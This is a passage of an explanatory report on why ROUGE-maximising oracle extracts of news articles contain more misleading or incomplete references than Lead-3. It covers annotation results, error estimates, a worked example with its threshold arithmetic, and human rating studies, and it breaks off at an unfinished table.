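| NeuSumm | Trained | 13.69 | 0.26 |
| RNN Ext RL | Trained | 12.89 | 0.27 |
| BanditSumm | Trained | 13.48 | 0.28 |
| HiStruct+ | Trained | 14.43 | 0.30 |
| PacSum with word counts | No training | 12.89 | 0.33 |
| Refresh | Trained | 12.96 | 0.36 |
| MI-unsup | No training | 10.62 | 0.38 |
| TextRank | No training | 11.06 | 0.46 |
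| TextRank with sentence embeddings | No training | 8.92 | 0.58 |
| **Sentence oracle** | Sees the reference | 25.09 | **0.63** |
| **Discourse-unit oracle** | Sees the reference | 33.38 | **1.04** |

Lead-3's score of 0.05 means that annotators marked five error types in total across its 100 summaries. At most five summaries had an error, and fewer if any summary had more than one type. The score is not the share of faulty sentences, since the 100 summaries contain 300 sentences.

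The scores count types of error, so an extract with three unclear pronouns gets one mark for incomplete coreference, the same as an extract with one. Annotators listed every unclear pronoun, and Zhang and colleagues report that many summaries had several incomplete references or connections. The scores therefore understate the number of individual errors, probably most for the systems that make the most errors.

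Across all 16 systems, summaries with at least one error averaged about 1.2 error types. At that rate, the sentence oracle's 63 marks would mean that about 53 of its extracts, or roughly half, had an error. The discourse-unit oracle averaged more than one error type per summary.

Oracles need a reference summary, so the other systems better indicate what readers might see. The two oracles produced an eighth of the summaries but received 29 per cent of the error marks. Without them, the average error score falls from 0.36 to 0.29. But every trained system still had an error score more than four times Lead-3's, including MatchSumm, which had the highest ROUGE-2 of any system that could not see the reference. The misleading extract about the steak-eating contest came from HeterGraph, whose error score of 0.24 was among the lowest for trained systems.

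### How certain is the gap?

The scores rest on only 100 articles, and a different sample would have given different counts. The following estimates of the uncertainty are rough calculations from the published scores and do not come from Zhang and colleagues. If errors occur independently, the standard error of a count is about its square root. The difference between the sentence oracle and Lead-3, with a 95 per cent margin of error, is then

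$$(63-5)\pm 1.96\sqrt{63+5}\approx 58\pm 16.$$

This gives a range of about 42 to 74 extra error types per 100 summaries, so chance in the choice of articles is very unlikely to explain the gap. The true range is somewhat wider because errors are not fully independent: one badly chosen sentence can cause several. Every system summarised the same articles, so the oracle did not get harder ones.

The ratio is much less certain. The sentence oracle had 12.6 times as many marks as Lead-3, but because Lead-3 had only five marks, the data are compatible with ratios from about 5 to 31. It is therefore safer to say that the oracle had many times as many marks than to give a figure as precise as twelve.

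The ranking near the top and bottom of the table is also uncertain. Lead-3 had 5 marks, and PacSum with BERT, which selects sentences by how central they are to the article, had 13. That difference could well be chance, so Lead-3 may not be more faithful than PacSum, which had a higher ROUGE-2. The sentence oracle's 63 marks are not clearly more than the 58 for TextRank with sentence embeddings. That TextRank system had the lowest ROUGE-2 in the study, so an extract can have many errors without matching the reference well. The discourse-unit oracle, though, had clearly more errors than every other system.

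### Counting only errors that break entailment

Under the narrow definition of faithfulness, only the marks for incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse count. They make up 81 of the study's 578 marks, or 14 per cent.

The printed table has only total scores, so it does not give the gap between the oracles and Lead-3 by this narrower standard. Those totals do show that Lead-3 had at most five such errors, and it probably had fewer. Zhang and colleagues write that the first three sentences usually form an intact discourse, but that a few cases need one more sentence to complete it. A missing sentence of this kind counts as incomplete discourse, which by their definition does not break entailment.

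The discourse-unit oracle still compares badly because it had more incorrect discourse errors than any other system, though there were only about 18 such errors in the whole study. The narrow count also leaves out this oracle's error about the quintuplets.

The evidence is weaker for the sentence oracle. If its errors had the same mix as those of all systems together, about nine of its 63 marks would be failures of entailment, compared with about one for Lead-3. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but the oracle's mix may have been different. Across the 16 systems, higher ROUGE-2 scores went with slightly fewer incorrect coreferences (a correlation of −0.28), so the oracles probably did not have many more of these than the average system. An average system had about five errors of the two incorrect types. If the sentence oracle also had five and Lead-3 had none, a difference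 that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

The large gap between the sentence oracle and Lead-3 therefore depends on counting incomplete passages and misleading selections as unfaithful. By the narrow definition, the oracle probably had more errors than Lead-3, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

### Could the annotators have been biased?

Two of the four annotators helped define the error types. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether annotators knew which system had produced a summary, but annotators could recognise some systems even without the names. The interface underlined the extracted sentences in the article, so anyone who saw the first three underlined could guess that the summary came from Lead-3. The discourse-unit oracle was also easy to recognise, because it selects pieces of sentences.

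An annotator who expected Lead-3 to be harmless might have searched its summaries less carefully. Annotators had to identify the faulty word or sentence, which discouraged unfounded marks against the oracles but did not prevent missed errors in Lead-3. Each summary had two annotators, which reduced this risk unless both had the same expectation. Even so, they would have had to miss dozens of errors in 300 sentences to account for the gap. Zhang and colleagues also call the oracles' poor result surprising, so they do not seem to have set out to prove it.

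The annotators also differed from ordinary readers because they had the full article in front of them and were looking for errors. They marked places where an extract departed from its article or became unclear. The study did not test how often someone who read only the extract would come to believe something false.

A different search method might have selected different sentences for the oracle, giving it a somewhat different error score. The scores are also per summary and not adjusted for length, so an oracle with more sentences than Lead-3's fixed three has more opportunities for error.

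### Beyond one collection of news

All 100 articles are English news stories. Zhang and colleagues expect their conclusions to be most useful where extracts make reasonably good summaries, as they do on this dataset, and less useful where reference summaries are highly abstractive.

They also ran a pilot outside news, on 23 oracle extracts of articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The pilot did not include Lead-3, so it provides no evidence on whether the opening of a scientific article is more faithful than an oracle extract. The sample is also too small for a precise error rate, since the margin of error for a proportion near one half is about 20 percentage points in either direction.

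As of late 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the comparison. The best outside evidence comes from studies in which people rated oracle extracts for other purposes.

### Other human ratings of oracle extracts

*Newsroom* has the most direct comparison, because its crowd workers rated both Lead-3 and an oracle. They judged summaries of 60 articles, with three people rating each summary. This oracle was more extreme than either of the two in the later study. It joined the longest runs of words that the article shared with the reference, in the order of the reference. Its ROUGE-2 on the full test set was about 76, compared with 21 for Lead-3. The table gives the average ratings (higher is better) and includes TextRank as an example of an ordinary extractive system.

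| Question | Lead-3 | TextRank | Phrase oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary capture the key points? | 3.98 | 3.61 | 2.91 |
| Are its details consistent with the article? | 4.13 | 3.92 | 3.26 |
| Are its sentences well written? | 4.13 | 3.87 | 3.09 |
| Do its parts fit together? | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.06 |

No system beat Lead-3, and the oracle did worse than most. Lead-3 was also well ahead on the second question, which comes closest to measuring faithfulness. These judgments agree with the result of Zhang and colleagues, and they come from crowd workers who had no part in defining that group's error types.

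The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about faithfulness. First, strings of phrases are often ungrammatical, and raters who struggle to read a summary may mark it down on every question. Second, a third of the 60 articles came from the part of the dataset where references copy the most. The oracle's ROUGE-1 there was almost 99, so it nearly reproduced the references. Raters of those extracts were in effect grading the publishers' own summaries, and may have disliked them.

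The other ratings come from *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), which introduced XSum, a collection of news articles that each have a one-sentence reference. Its oracle selects the single sentence with the best ROUGE score. Crowd workers compared pairs of summaries for 50 articles and chose the better one for informativeness and fluency. A system's score is the share of times people chose it as better minus the share of times they chose it as worse. The oracle scored −0.121, far below the human-written references at 0.431, and did not differ significantly from any of the three abstractive systems in the test.

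Other participants read only the summaries and answered 100 questions about the main facts. They got 15.7 per cent right with the oracle's sentence, the lowest result, and 46.05 per cent with the best abstractive system's summary. For one article, the reference reports that Dick Advocaat has resigned as manager of the football club Sunderland, but the oracle chose a sentence that says Newcastle "are the only team below them" in the Premier League. That sentence matches the reference in naming the league and in several small words, but it mentions neither the manager nor the resignation. "Them" also has no antecedent, which Zhang and colleagues would call an incomplete coreference.

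These results mainly concern coverage, since nobody asked the participants whether a summary was misleading. A one-sentence extract also has no second sentence to supply a wrong antecedent. The results lack the comparison of most interest here because Narayan and colleagues left the opening sentence out of the human tests as "significantly inferior" to the other systems. They report only ROUGE scores for it, so they seem to have excluded it based on word overlap.

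*What is this Article about?* (2019), by the same researchers, found the opposite result for oracles. It repeated both tests on 50 articles from the most abstractive part of the Newsroom collection. People preferred the oracle extracts to everything else. The oracle scored 0.473, significantly above the 0.130 for the human-written references, and the best abstractive system scored −0.047. Participants could answer 41.31 per cent of the questions from the oracle extracts, against 23.28 per cent from the best abstractive system's summaries.

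Length is part of the explanation. This oracle could select several sentences, and its extracts averaged about 39 words, compared with 23 for the references and 19 to 24 for the abstractive systems. The references were also weak. Many advertise an article without summarising it, and raters in a separate test found fewer than half fully informative. One reads, in full, "Installations will take place in 100 stores." The researchers again left the article's opening out of the comparison, so the study does not show whether people would have preferred the oracle to the opening.

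The result shows that people can like oracle extracts, at least when the alternatives are short or vague. But people were again judging informativeness and fluency, and an extract can do well on both while misleading its reader. In one example from the study, the reference introduces an article about homemade natural cleaning products. The oracle extract begins with a sentence about trying to avoid chemical cleaners and finding that "my stash doubled". The next sentence starts "Here's how to make them" and recommends vinegar or lemon juice. In the article, "them" presumably means the natural products, but the only cleaners in the extract are the chemical ones.

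## Why does maximising ROUGE pick sentences that mislead when put together?

If a sentence that tells the reader who "he" is shares few words with the reference summary, its unmatched words can lower the ROUGE F1 score. A search for the highest score would then leave that sentence out but could still keep the next one, which begins with "he".

### An invented example

This invented article has four sentences:

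1. "Mayor Tom Cole will resign in June."
2. "The union backed the decision."
3. "Its leader, Raj Patel, spoke to reporters on Monday."
4. "He called the pay offer an insult."

Its reference summary, also invented, has 14 words: "Mayor Tom Cole to resign in June. Union leader called pay offer an insult." In sentence 4 of the article, "he" refers to Patel.

Greedy search, which keeps adding the sentence that raises the score most, starts with sentence 1. Six of its seven words are in the reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.571. Sentence 4 adds five more matches and raises the score to 0.786. Neither remaining sentence would raise it, so the search stops with "Mayor Tom Cole will resign in June. He called the pay offer an insult." A reader will take "he" to be the mayor, and may conclude that Cole is resigning over his pay.

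| Extract | Words | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 F1 | Who "he" seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 4 (oracle)** | 14 | 11 | **0.786** | Cole, which is wrong |
| 1, 2, 4 | 19 | 12 | 0.727 | Cole, which is wrong |
| 1, 3, 4 | 23 | 13 | 0.703 | Patel, but "its leader" has no antecedent |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 0.667 | Patel |
| **1, 2, 3 (Lead-3)** | 21 | 9 | **0.514** | No "he" in the extract |

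The misleading extract scores highest of all 15 possible extracts, so an exact search would choose it too. Adding sentence 3 gives "he" the right meaning but lowers the score to 0.703, and "its" still refers to nothing. Only the whole article, which scores 0.667, is both complete and clear. Lead-3 leaves out the insult, which is half of the reference, but it doesn't attribute anything to the wrong man.

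Fixing the length at three sentences would not help here. The highest-scoring three-sentence extract is sentences 1, 2 and 4, because sentence 2 has fewer unmatched words than sentence 3, and "he" still appears to refer to the mayor. Scoring by ROUGE-2 would give even less reason to include the context, since neither sentence 2 nor sentence 3 shares a word pair with the reference.

### When does another sentence raise the score?

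The example follows a general rule. Suppose an extract has $c$ words, the reference has $r$ words, and they share $m$. The formula for F1 then simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Now add a sentence of $l$ words that brings $o$ new matches. A word counts as a new match only if the extract has not already used up that word's occurrences in the reference. The score rises if

$$\frac{2(m+o)}{c+l+r}>\frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

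Multiplying out and cancelling the common terms leaves $o(c+r)>ml$, or

$$\frac{o}{l}>\frac{m}{c+r}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The share of the sentence's words that are new matches must therefore exceed half the current score. After the first round of the example, that threshold is 0.571/2, or about 0.29. Sentence 4 passes, with five new matches in seven words (0.71), and the threshold rises to 0.39. Sentence 2 then fails with one new match in five words (0.20), and sentence 3 fails because it has two in nine (0.22) and would need four.

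Greedy search only adds sentences that raise the score, so the threshold rises with every addition. In the example, a sentence with a share of 0.3 would have passed after the first round and failed after the second. New matches also become scarcer, because the extract has already matched many of the reference's words. An exact oracle with no length limit also leaves out only sentences that fail the test, since adding one that passed would produce a higher score. A better search algorithm would not solve the problem.

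On real news the threshold is lower than in the example but still high. *Discourse-Aware Neural Extractive Text Summarization* (Xu, Gan and colleagues, 2019) reports an average ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.556 for sentence oracles on CNN/Daily Mail, which implies a threshold of about 0.28 at the end of the search. Sentences in the similar oracles built for *At Which Level Should We Extract?* (Zhou, Wei and Zhou, 2020) averaged 27 words, and a context sentence of that length would need about eight new matches. This is a rough figure, because both inputs are averages and come from separately built oracles.

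Some context sentences do pass, for instance when the reference repeats the name and several other words, and many news sentences need no context. This may be why about half of the sentence oracle's extracts had no error, as estimated in the previous section.

### Pronouns in the article, names in the reference

If sentence 4 of the invented article began with "Patel" instead of "He", the oracle extract would be accurate, but its score would still be 0.786 because neither word is in the reference. ROUGE cannot account for who a pronoun refers to. It also gives an extract the same score whether its sentences were next to each other in the article or twenty sentences apart.

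The way editors write highlights adds to the problem. Each bullet point has to make sense almost alone, so it often names a person whom the article calls "he" after naming him in the previous sentence. Zhou and colleagues reprint a CNN story about Etan Patz, a six-year-old who disappeared in New York in 1979. The reference summary says that Pedro Hernandez confessed three years ago. The article names Hernandez at the end of a 36-word sentence about a jury, then continues, "He confessed to police three years ago."

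Five of the seven words in that short sentence are in the reference, as are 12 of the 21 words in an earlier sentence about the boy's photo on milk cartons. By a simple word count, the two sentences together score a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.53. To raise that score, new matches would have to make up more than 0.27 of an added sentence's words. The sentence that names Hernandez has seven new matches in 36 words, a share of 0.19, so adding it would lower the score to 0.48. Without it, the missing boy is the only male mentioned, and the extract reads as if he had confessed. The article's actual oracle may be different, but the calculation shows how a real sentence that names someone can fall below the threshold.

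References also condense points from different parts of an article, and people disagree about which points to include. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they relied on. Five people worked on each article. The articles had about 17 sentences on average, of which 5.4 were highlighted by at least one person but only 0.6 by three or more. An oracle built from a single reference picks sentences that match the points one editor chose, wherever they appear in the article.

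A sentence can match the reference's words while missing its meaning. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a reference sentence that calls the football managers Jose Mourinho and Louis van Gaal pals. The source sentence with the highest ROUGE score names both men but reports a pundit's opinion that van Gaal's greatest achievement was the making of Mourinho. The sentence that describes their friendship begins "The duo have been friends" and scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

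To measure how often this matters, Mao and colleagues took CNN/Daily Mail articles whose references are close to the source and marked every source sentence that expresses part of the reference. Of the sentences that greedy ROUGE-1 search selected, 58.2 per cent were marked, slightly fewer than the 61.0 per cent for Lead-3. When they instead searched for the best match to each reference sentence separately, also by ROUGE-1 F1, the figure was 88.9 per cent. This may be because a search against the whole reference can collect stray matches from several of its sentences at once. However, the comparison favours separate matching, because the annotators had seen ROUGE's closest match to each reference sentence as a suggestion. It also covers only content. The annotators deliberately ignored whether a sentence used a name or a pronoun, having found the references "capricious" in such choices.

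### Faults in the references

Some references contain material that doesn't belong in a summary. Using simple text patterns, Kryściński and colleagues found links to other articles, placeholder text, leftover web code and uninformative passages in 0.47 per cent of the references in CNN/Daily Mail's training set, 5.92 per cent in its validation set and 4.19 per cent in its test set. One reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with an invitation to read about his team's second Christmas party.

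Simple patterns catch only obvious faults. Mao and colleagues read 150 test examples by hand and found at least one noisy sentence in 41 of the references (27.3 per cent). Their standard was broader and more subjective than the patterns, since they counted unimportant details and random quotations as noise, as well as material absent from the article. Some of the 150 examples were not chosen at random.

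Faulty references can affect an oracle in at least two ways. If the reference includes something the article lacks, no source sentence can supply it, but sentences that share its words still score higher. One reference that Mao and colleagues list includes a prompt to click for the latest news on Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao. Any sentence with both boxers' full names would match at least four words of this prompt, whatever it reported about them. A reference can also favour a sentence that is unclear on its own. Another reference includes the quotation "I had a small moment of awe," followed by "she said". If a sentence in the article has the same words, it will score very well and can enter the extract without the sentence that identifies "she".

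A later audit suggests that invented facts are less of a problem in CNN/Daily Mail than in other datasets. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) scored the references of three news datasets with three automatic consistency checkers. CNN/Daily Mail scored highest by a large margin on all three, which they attribute to how closely its references copy the articles. They also cite an earlier finding that over 70 per cent of XSum references contain factual inconsistencies. XSum uses each article's first sentence as the reference and removes it from the article, so the remaining text lacks any facts given only in that sentence.

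Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that oracle extracts mislead. The error in the Patz and Hernandez example can be explained without noise. At the rate Kryściński and colleagues found, only about four of the 100 articles in the annotation study would have an obviously faulty reference, but roughly 50 of the sentence-oracle extracts were faulty. The broader definition of noise would cover perhaps a quarter of the articles, but nobody appears to have checked whether oracles make more errors on those.

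### Smaller units, more overlap and more broken links

On the CNN/Daily Mail test set, Zhou and colleagues compared an oracle that selects whole sentences with one that selects clauses. Both oracles maximised ROUGE-2 F1.

| | Sentence oracle | Clause oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 70.5 | 52.8 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| ROUGE-2 precision | 34.0% | 43.5% |

Zhou and colleagues wanted shorter summaries with less unnecessary content. Their human judges found less of it when a trained system selected clauses, and preferred that system's summaries overall. But the judges always ranked the whole-sentence system first for readability, while the clause system's average rank was 1.24. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower readability to fragmented clauses and errors by the software that divided the sentences.

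The rule for adding a sentence also applies to smaller units. When each clause is tested separately, a phrase such as "police fear" is left out unless enough of its own words are in the reference. Smaller units also raise the overlap with the reference, which makes the test stricter. The discourse-unit oracle of Xu and colleagues averaged a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.616, so its final threshold was about 0.31, compared with 0.28 for sentences.

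As partial protection, Xu and colleagues use software to work out which units of a sentence depend on others, and they require the oracle to include any unit that a selected one needs. In one of their examples, selecting a clause about a boy being carried to an Ebola treatment centre also brings in two earlier parts of the sentence. These rules are meant to keep the text grammatical, and they do not ensure that a reader knows who a pronoun refers to. Xu and colleagues give the example "Johnny is believed to have drowned, but actually he is fine, the police say." Selecting only the middle unit gives "actually he is fine", which omits Johnny's name and the police as the source.

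According to Zhang and colleagues, the discourse-unit oracle had the most incorrect discourse errors because joining discourse units increases the risk of a misleading context. Each cut can make text that was separate in the article appear to belong together. Two such cuts produced the claim that 200 climbers died cleaning up Everest.

Selecting phrases instead of whole sentences can occasionally help. In the Patz story, the phrase "charged in his killing, Pedro Hernandez" would add four new matches in six words and pass the test easily, although the sentence containing it fails. A system that could select this phrase would supply the name, though not in a readable sentence.

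### Where the best-scoring sentences are

Zhang and colleagues explain the sentence oracle's errors differently. They write that it often takes sentences from the middle of the article, where a sentence is more likely to contain a pronoun or linking word that depends on earlier text. They did not test this explanation or report how errors varied with a sentence's position.

*Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) also found that oracles choose sentences from outside the first three far more often than trained systems do. Its oracle selected the three sentences in each CNN/Daily Mail article with the highest average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Only 27.24 per cent of the selected sentences were among the article's first three, an average of less than one per extract, compared with 58 to 71 per cent for the trained systems measured.

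The oracle still favours the beginning. Three sentences chosen at random from an average article would overlap with Lead-3 by about 8 to 11 per cent, depending on how software splits the text into sentences. Xu and colleagues found that around 25 per cent of oracle sentences come after the tenth sentence. Kedzie and colleagues found that 28.3 per cent come from the second half of the article, compared with the 50 per cent expected from an even spread. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) shows that oracle sentences lean towards the start in CNN/Daily Mail, more so than in XSum. In *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023), ChatGPT's selections from 1,000 of the articles came earlier than the oracle's.

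Choosing sentences from beyond the opening can be right, because an extract limited to the opening would miss some important ones. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to mark the most important sentences in 100 articles, nearly 60 per cent of the selections were in the first third, about 25 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the last. The oracle's later sentences may therefore be good choices individually but still mislead without the sentences around them.

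One comparison suggests that distance from the opening is not the whole explanation. Padmakumar and He (2021), in *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information*, report that only 21.4 per cent of the sentences their system selected were among the first three. The system, listed as MI-unsup in the annotation study, therefore selected sentences from beyond the first three at least as often as Grenander's oracle did. Yet it received 38 error marks in that study and the sentence oracle received 63, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The comparison is indirect, because the percentages come from the whole test set and the error marks from 100 articles, and the two oracles may have selected different sentences.

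Length is also unlikely to explain the difference. The sentence oracle that Zhou and colleagues built selected 2.6 sentences on average, fewer than Lead-3's three. If the oracle in the annotation study was similar, its extracts had fewer opportunities for error than Lead-3's but still contained many more errors.

### Separating position from broken adjacency

An oracle's sentences tend to come from later in the article and to appear without the sentences that surrounded them, whereas Lead-3 takes consecutive sentences from the start. Comparing the two therefore cannot show whether the position of the sentences or the missing context matters more.

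Research on how systems find important sentences has faced a similar problem. When Kedzie and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the training articles, the trained system's ROUGE-2 recall fell from 25.6 to 21.7. Grenander and colleagues pointed out that shuffling destroys both position and context, so they also tried inserting one unrelated sentence at or near the start of each article. This shifts the sentences after it by one place but leaves nearly all of them with their usual neighbours. Performance still fell, and they concluded that the loss of position cues was the main cause. But they measured ROUGE, so their result does not show what misleads readers.

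A test for misleading extracts could vary the two factors separately. For each article, researchers would make four extracts of three sentences, for example:

| | Consecutive sentences | Sentences with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| From the opening | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| From the middle | 15, 16, 17 | 15, 17, 19 |

Annotators who did not know the purpose of the test would then mark the same five types of error in all four. If position is the main cause, both extracts from the middle should have many errors, even the one with consecutive sentences. If broken adjacency is the main cause, the two extracts with gaps should have more errors than the other two, even the one from the opening. Any extract that starts in the middle also lacks the text before its first sentence, so the researchers should count errors in first sentences separately.

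A fifth and a sixth extract could test the effect of ROUGE itself. The fifth would be the oracle, and the sixth would be chosen without the reference but have the same number of sentences, from the same part of the article and with gaps of the same size. If the oracle had more errors than the sixth extract, selecting for word overlap would cause errors beyond those that come from its effect on position and gaps, as the rule about context sentences predicts.

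A rougher version needs no new annotation, because Zhang and colleagues released their 1,600 labelled summaries. Researchers could record each extracted sentence's position in the article and whether the extract also includes the sentence that comes before it there, then check which better predicts an error. This would be weaker evidence than the experiment, because the systems also differ in other ways.

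## Why does Lead-3 avoid most of these errors, and where does it fail?

A Lead-3 extract omits nothing that comes before or between its sentences, so it rarely contains a pronoun or other expression that refers to something missing. It can still leave out the main news, and it sometimes misleads readers about how a story ends.

### Why an unbroken opening keeps its references

Most anaphors and linking terms point backward, to text that the reader has already seen. Let $N(i)$ be the set of other sentences that a reader needs in order to understand sentence $i$. An extract $S$ keeps its links if

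$$N(i)\subseteq S\quad\text{for every sentence } i \text{ in } S.$$

If every link points backward, $N(i)$ contains only sentences that come before sentence $i$. The first three sentences of any text then meet the condition, and so do the first two or the first ten.

An unbroken passage from the middle of an article is less protected from these errors because it can depend on earlier sentences. In the Everest article, sentences 4 to 6 describe the Indian army's plan to collect waste, the mountain's location and the team's departure date. Within this passage, "the 34-member team" clearly means the climbing group in sentence 4. But sentence 4 begins "That's why", and the reason is in the first three sentences. The passage also never names Mount Everest, because the journalist had already done so in the first sentence.

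A simple model shows how gaps and position combine. Suppose that every sentence except the first has a probability $p$ of depending on the sentence just before it, and never depends on any other. A link can then break only where a run of consecutive sentences begins, unless the run begins with the article's first sentence. For the four extracts in the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section, the model gives these results:

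| Sentences in the extract | Runs that begin after sentence 1 | Expected broken links |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2 | $2p$ |
| 15, 16, 17 | 1 | $p$ |
| 15, 17, 19 | 3 | $3p$ |

In this model, an extract with gaps near the opening does worse than an unbroken passage from the middle. Real articles also have longer links, such as a surname that depends on an introduction ten sentences earlier. These links add risk for any passage from the middle, but not for Lead-3.

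Results for BanditSum, one of the trained systems in the annotation study, provide some evidence that gaps matter. Grenander and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the sentences it selects are among the article's first three, or roughly two in each three-sentence extract. Annotators still gave it 28 error marks, compared with five for Lead-3, which suggests that closeness to the opening is not enough to prevent errors. A single sentence from further down may often be enough to cause a problem, although the 70 per cent comes from the whole test set and the marks from only 100 articles.

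Lead-3 can still break links that point forward. A phrase such as "on one side" needs its "on another", and a question may need its answer. Lead-3 breaks such a link only if the second part comes after the third sentence. In the steak-contest article, "on one side" is in the second sentence and "on another" is in the third, so Lead-3 includes both.

### Why the opening of a news story usually contains the news

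An extract can be clear, with its references intact, and still omit the main point, as the first three sentences of a joke omit the punchline. Lead-3 covers the main points of many news stories because journalists traditionally put the most important information first and the details later. This structure is usually called the inverted pyramid (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*). Researchers call the resulting concentration of important content near the start "lead bias".

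Grenander and colleagues reprint a cricket report whose opening gives the result of a match between Bangladesh and Pakistan, the leading batsmen, both teams' scores and the date of the next match. The reference summary gives the same facts with a few details removed, and 42 of its 44 words also appear in the opening.

Contiguity keeps references and connections intact, but a contiguous extract can still mislead readers by leaving out the outcome. The inverted pyramid helps prevent this error, because Lead-3 always includes the outcome when the article states it in the first sentence.

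Lead-3 can keep its references intact and still miss the main news. The opening of the Everest article has no broken links, but it ends just before the main news, the plan to remove the trash. The passage from the middle includes the plan but starts with a broken link to earlier text. Zhang and colleagues reprint five articles to illustrate errors by other systems. Lead-3 would keep its references intact in all five, but it would miss the main news in two of them, the Everest and steak-contest stories.

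News editors' habits made an article's opening a difficult baseline to beat long before neural networks. In 1995, Brandow, Mitze and Rau tested a system that scored sentences by their characteristic words. They used it to summarize 250 documents from newswires, magazines and newspapers, each at lengths of 60, 150 and 250 words. The opening text was generally a better summary than the system's output.

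At the Document Understanding Conference in 2001 and 2002, participants had to summarise a single news article in 100 words. Nenkova reviewed the results in *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (2005) and found that no system had beaten the article's opening by a statistically significant margin. The organisers dropped the task after 2002. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues found that the best systems still only slightly outperformed Lead-3 on the standard benchmarks.

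### How people rated Lead-3

If Lead-3's main advantage is that its sentences are contiguous, people should rate it well above other extractive systems for how its sentences fit together, and less far above them for what the sentences contain. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three people who had written about summarisation to rate summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5. Coherence meant that a summary builds from sentence to sentence rather than just heaping related information together. Consistency meant that the article entails every statement in the summary.

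| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| RNES | 3.71 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.06 |
| BanditSum | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| NeuSum | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| Reference summary | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Lead-3's advantage was largest for coherence, where it led BanditSum and NeuSum by about 0.9 points, compared with only about 0.3 for relevance. Its coherence rating also matched those of BART and Pegasus, two of the best abstractive systems of the time. The reference summaries did poorly partly because they joined bullet points together and included links to other articles.

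According to Grenander and colleagues, RNES and BanditSum both take just under 70 per cent of their sentences from an article's first three. RNES's training also rewarded choosing sentences that fit together, and its coherence rating was 0.43 points higher than BanditSum's. This suggests that how well sentences fit together affects readers, separately from where the sentences come from. The evidence is indirect, since Grenander and colleagues measured their own version of RNES and the two systems differ in other ways.

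All four extractive systems scored almost 5 for consistency, as the narrow definition of faithfulness predicts for copied sentences. But BanditSum and NeuSum received 28 and 26 error marks in the annotation study, which used a different sample of the same dataset. Most of the errors in that study were incomplete references and connections, which a scale based on entailment is not designed to penalise.

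These ratings are more reliable than a single round would have produced. Agreement among the three experts was low at first (0.41, where 1 is perfect) but rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the scores on which they differed most. Fabbri and colleagues also collected ratings from crowd workers, which had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings, so the crowd ratings of Lead-3 and the phrase oracle in *Newsroom* call for caution, even though they support the same conclusion.

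Lead-3 does less well when people count missing and unnecessary content. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, had annotators mark individual errors in the output of ten systems on 150 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Their method, PolyTope, weights each error by its severity to give an overall score out of 100. The four extractive systems had these results:

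| | Unnecessary content | Missing key points | Repetition | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertSumExt | 160 | 185 | 9 | 86.03 |
| SummaRuNNer | 156 | 193 | 36 | 85.43 |
| Lead-3 | 329 | 196 | 17 | 81.96 |
| TextRank | 272 | 309 | 12 | 77.07 |

Lead-3 came third of the four. It missed about 1.3 key points per article, hardly more than the two trained systems, but it included about twice as much unnecessary content. It always copies the first three sentences, so it can't skip a second sentence full of minor details.

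PolyTope recorded no errors for misrepresenting the article in any of the extractive systems. It has no category for a pronoun that has lost its antecedent, so Lead-3 got no credit for its intact references, which set it apart. PolyTope does measure coverage and concision, where Lead-3 is ordinary.

The two studies seem to disagree about relevance. Fabbri and colleagues told raters to penalise excess information, and Lead-3 still came first among the extractive systems. Huang and colleagues found more excess in Lead-3 than in any other system. Part of the disagreement may arise because the studies compared Lead-3 with different trained systems. Raters who give one score for the whole summary may also forgive extra details if the text reads well, while annotators who mark each passage have to record them.

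*Query Focused Multi-Document Summarization with Distant Supervision* (2020) answers queries with sentences selected from several documents, rather than summarizing a single news article. Crowd workers found its summaries about as coherent as those of a baseline that takes opening sentences, but more relevant to the query and less redundant. So a system that skips parts of the text can match an opening for coherence, at least to crowd workers.

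### When the important part comes later

Some news stories begin with a scene, a question or a general remark. In an extreme example from Grenander and colleagues, the first three sentences are "Standing up for what you believe. What does it cost you ..." According to the reference summary, Memories Pizza, in an Indiana town, closed after an online threat, and its owners say they would refuse to cater a same-sex couple's wedding. The three sentences share no words with the reference, so Lead-3's ROUGE scores are all 0.

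Grenander and colleagues tested how much the position of the important content matters. They ranked the test articles by the average position of their summary sentences, then took the 100 articles where these sentences came earliest, the 100 where they came latest and the 100 closest to the median. The scores are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1.

| Position of the summary sentences | Lead-3 | Oracle | Lead-3 as a share of the oracle |
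|---|---|---|---|
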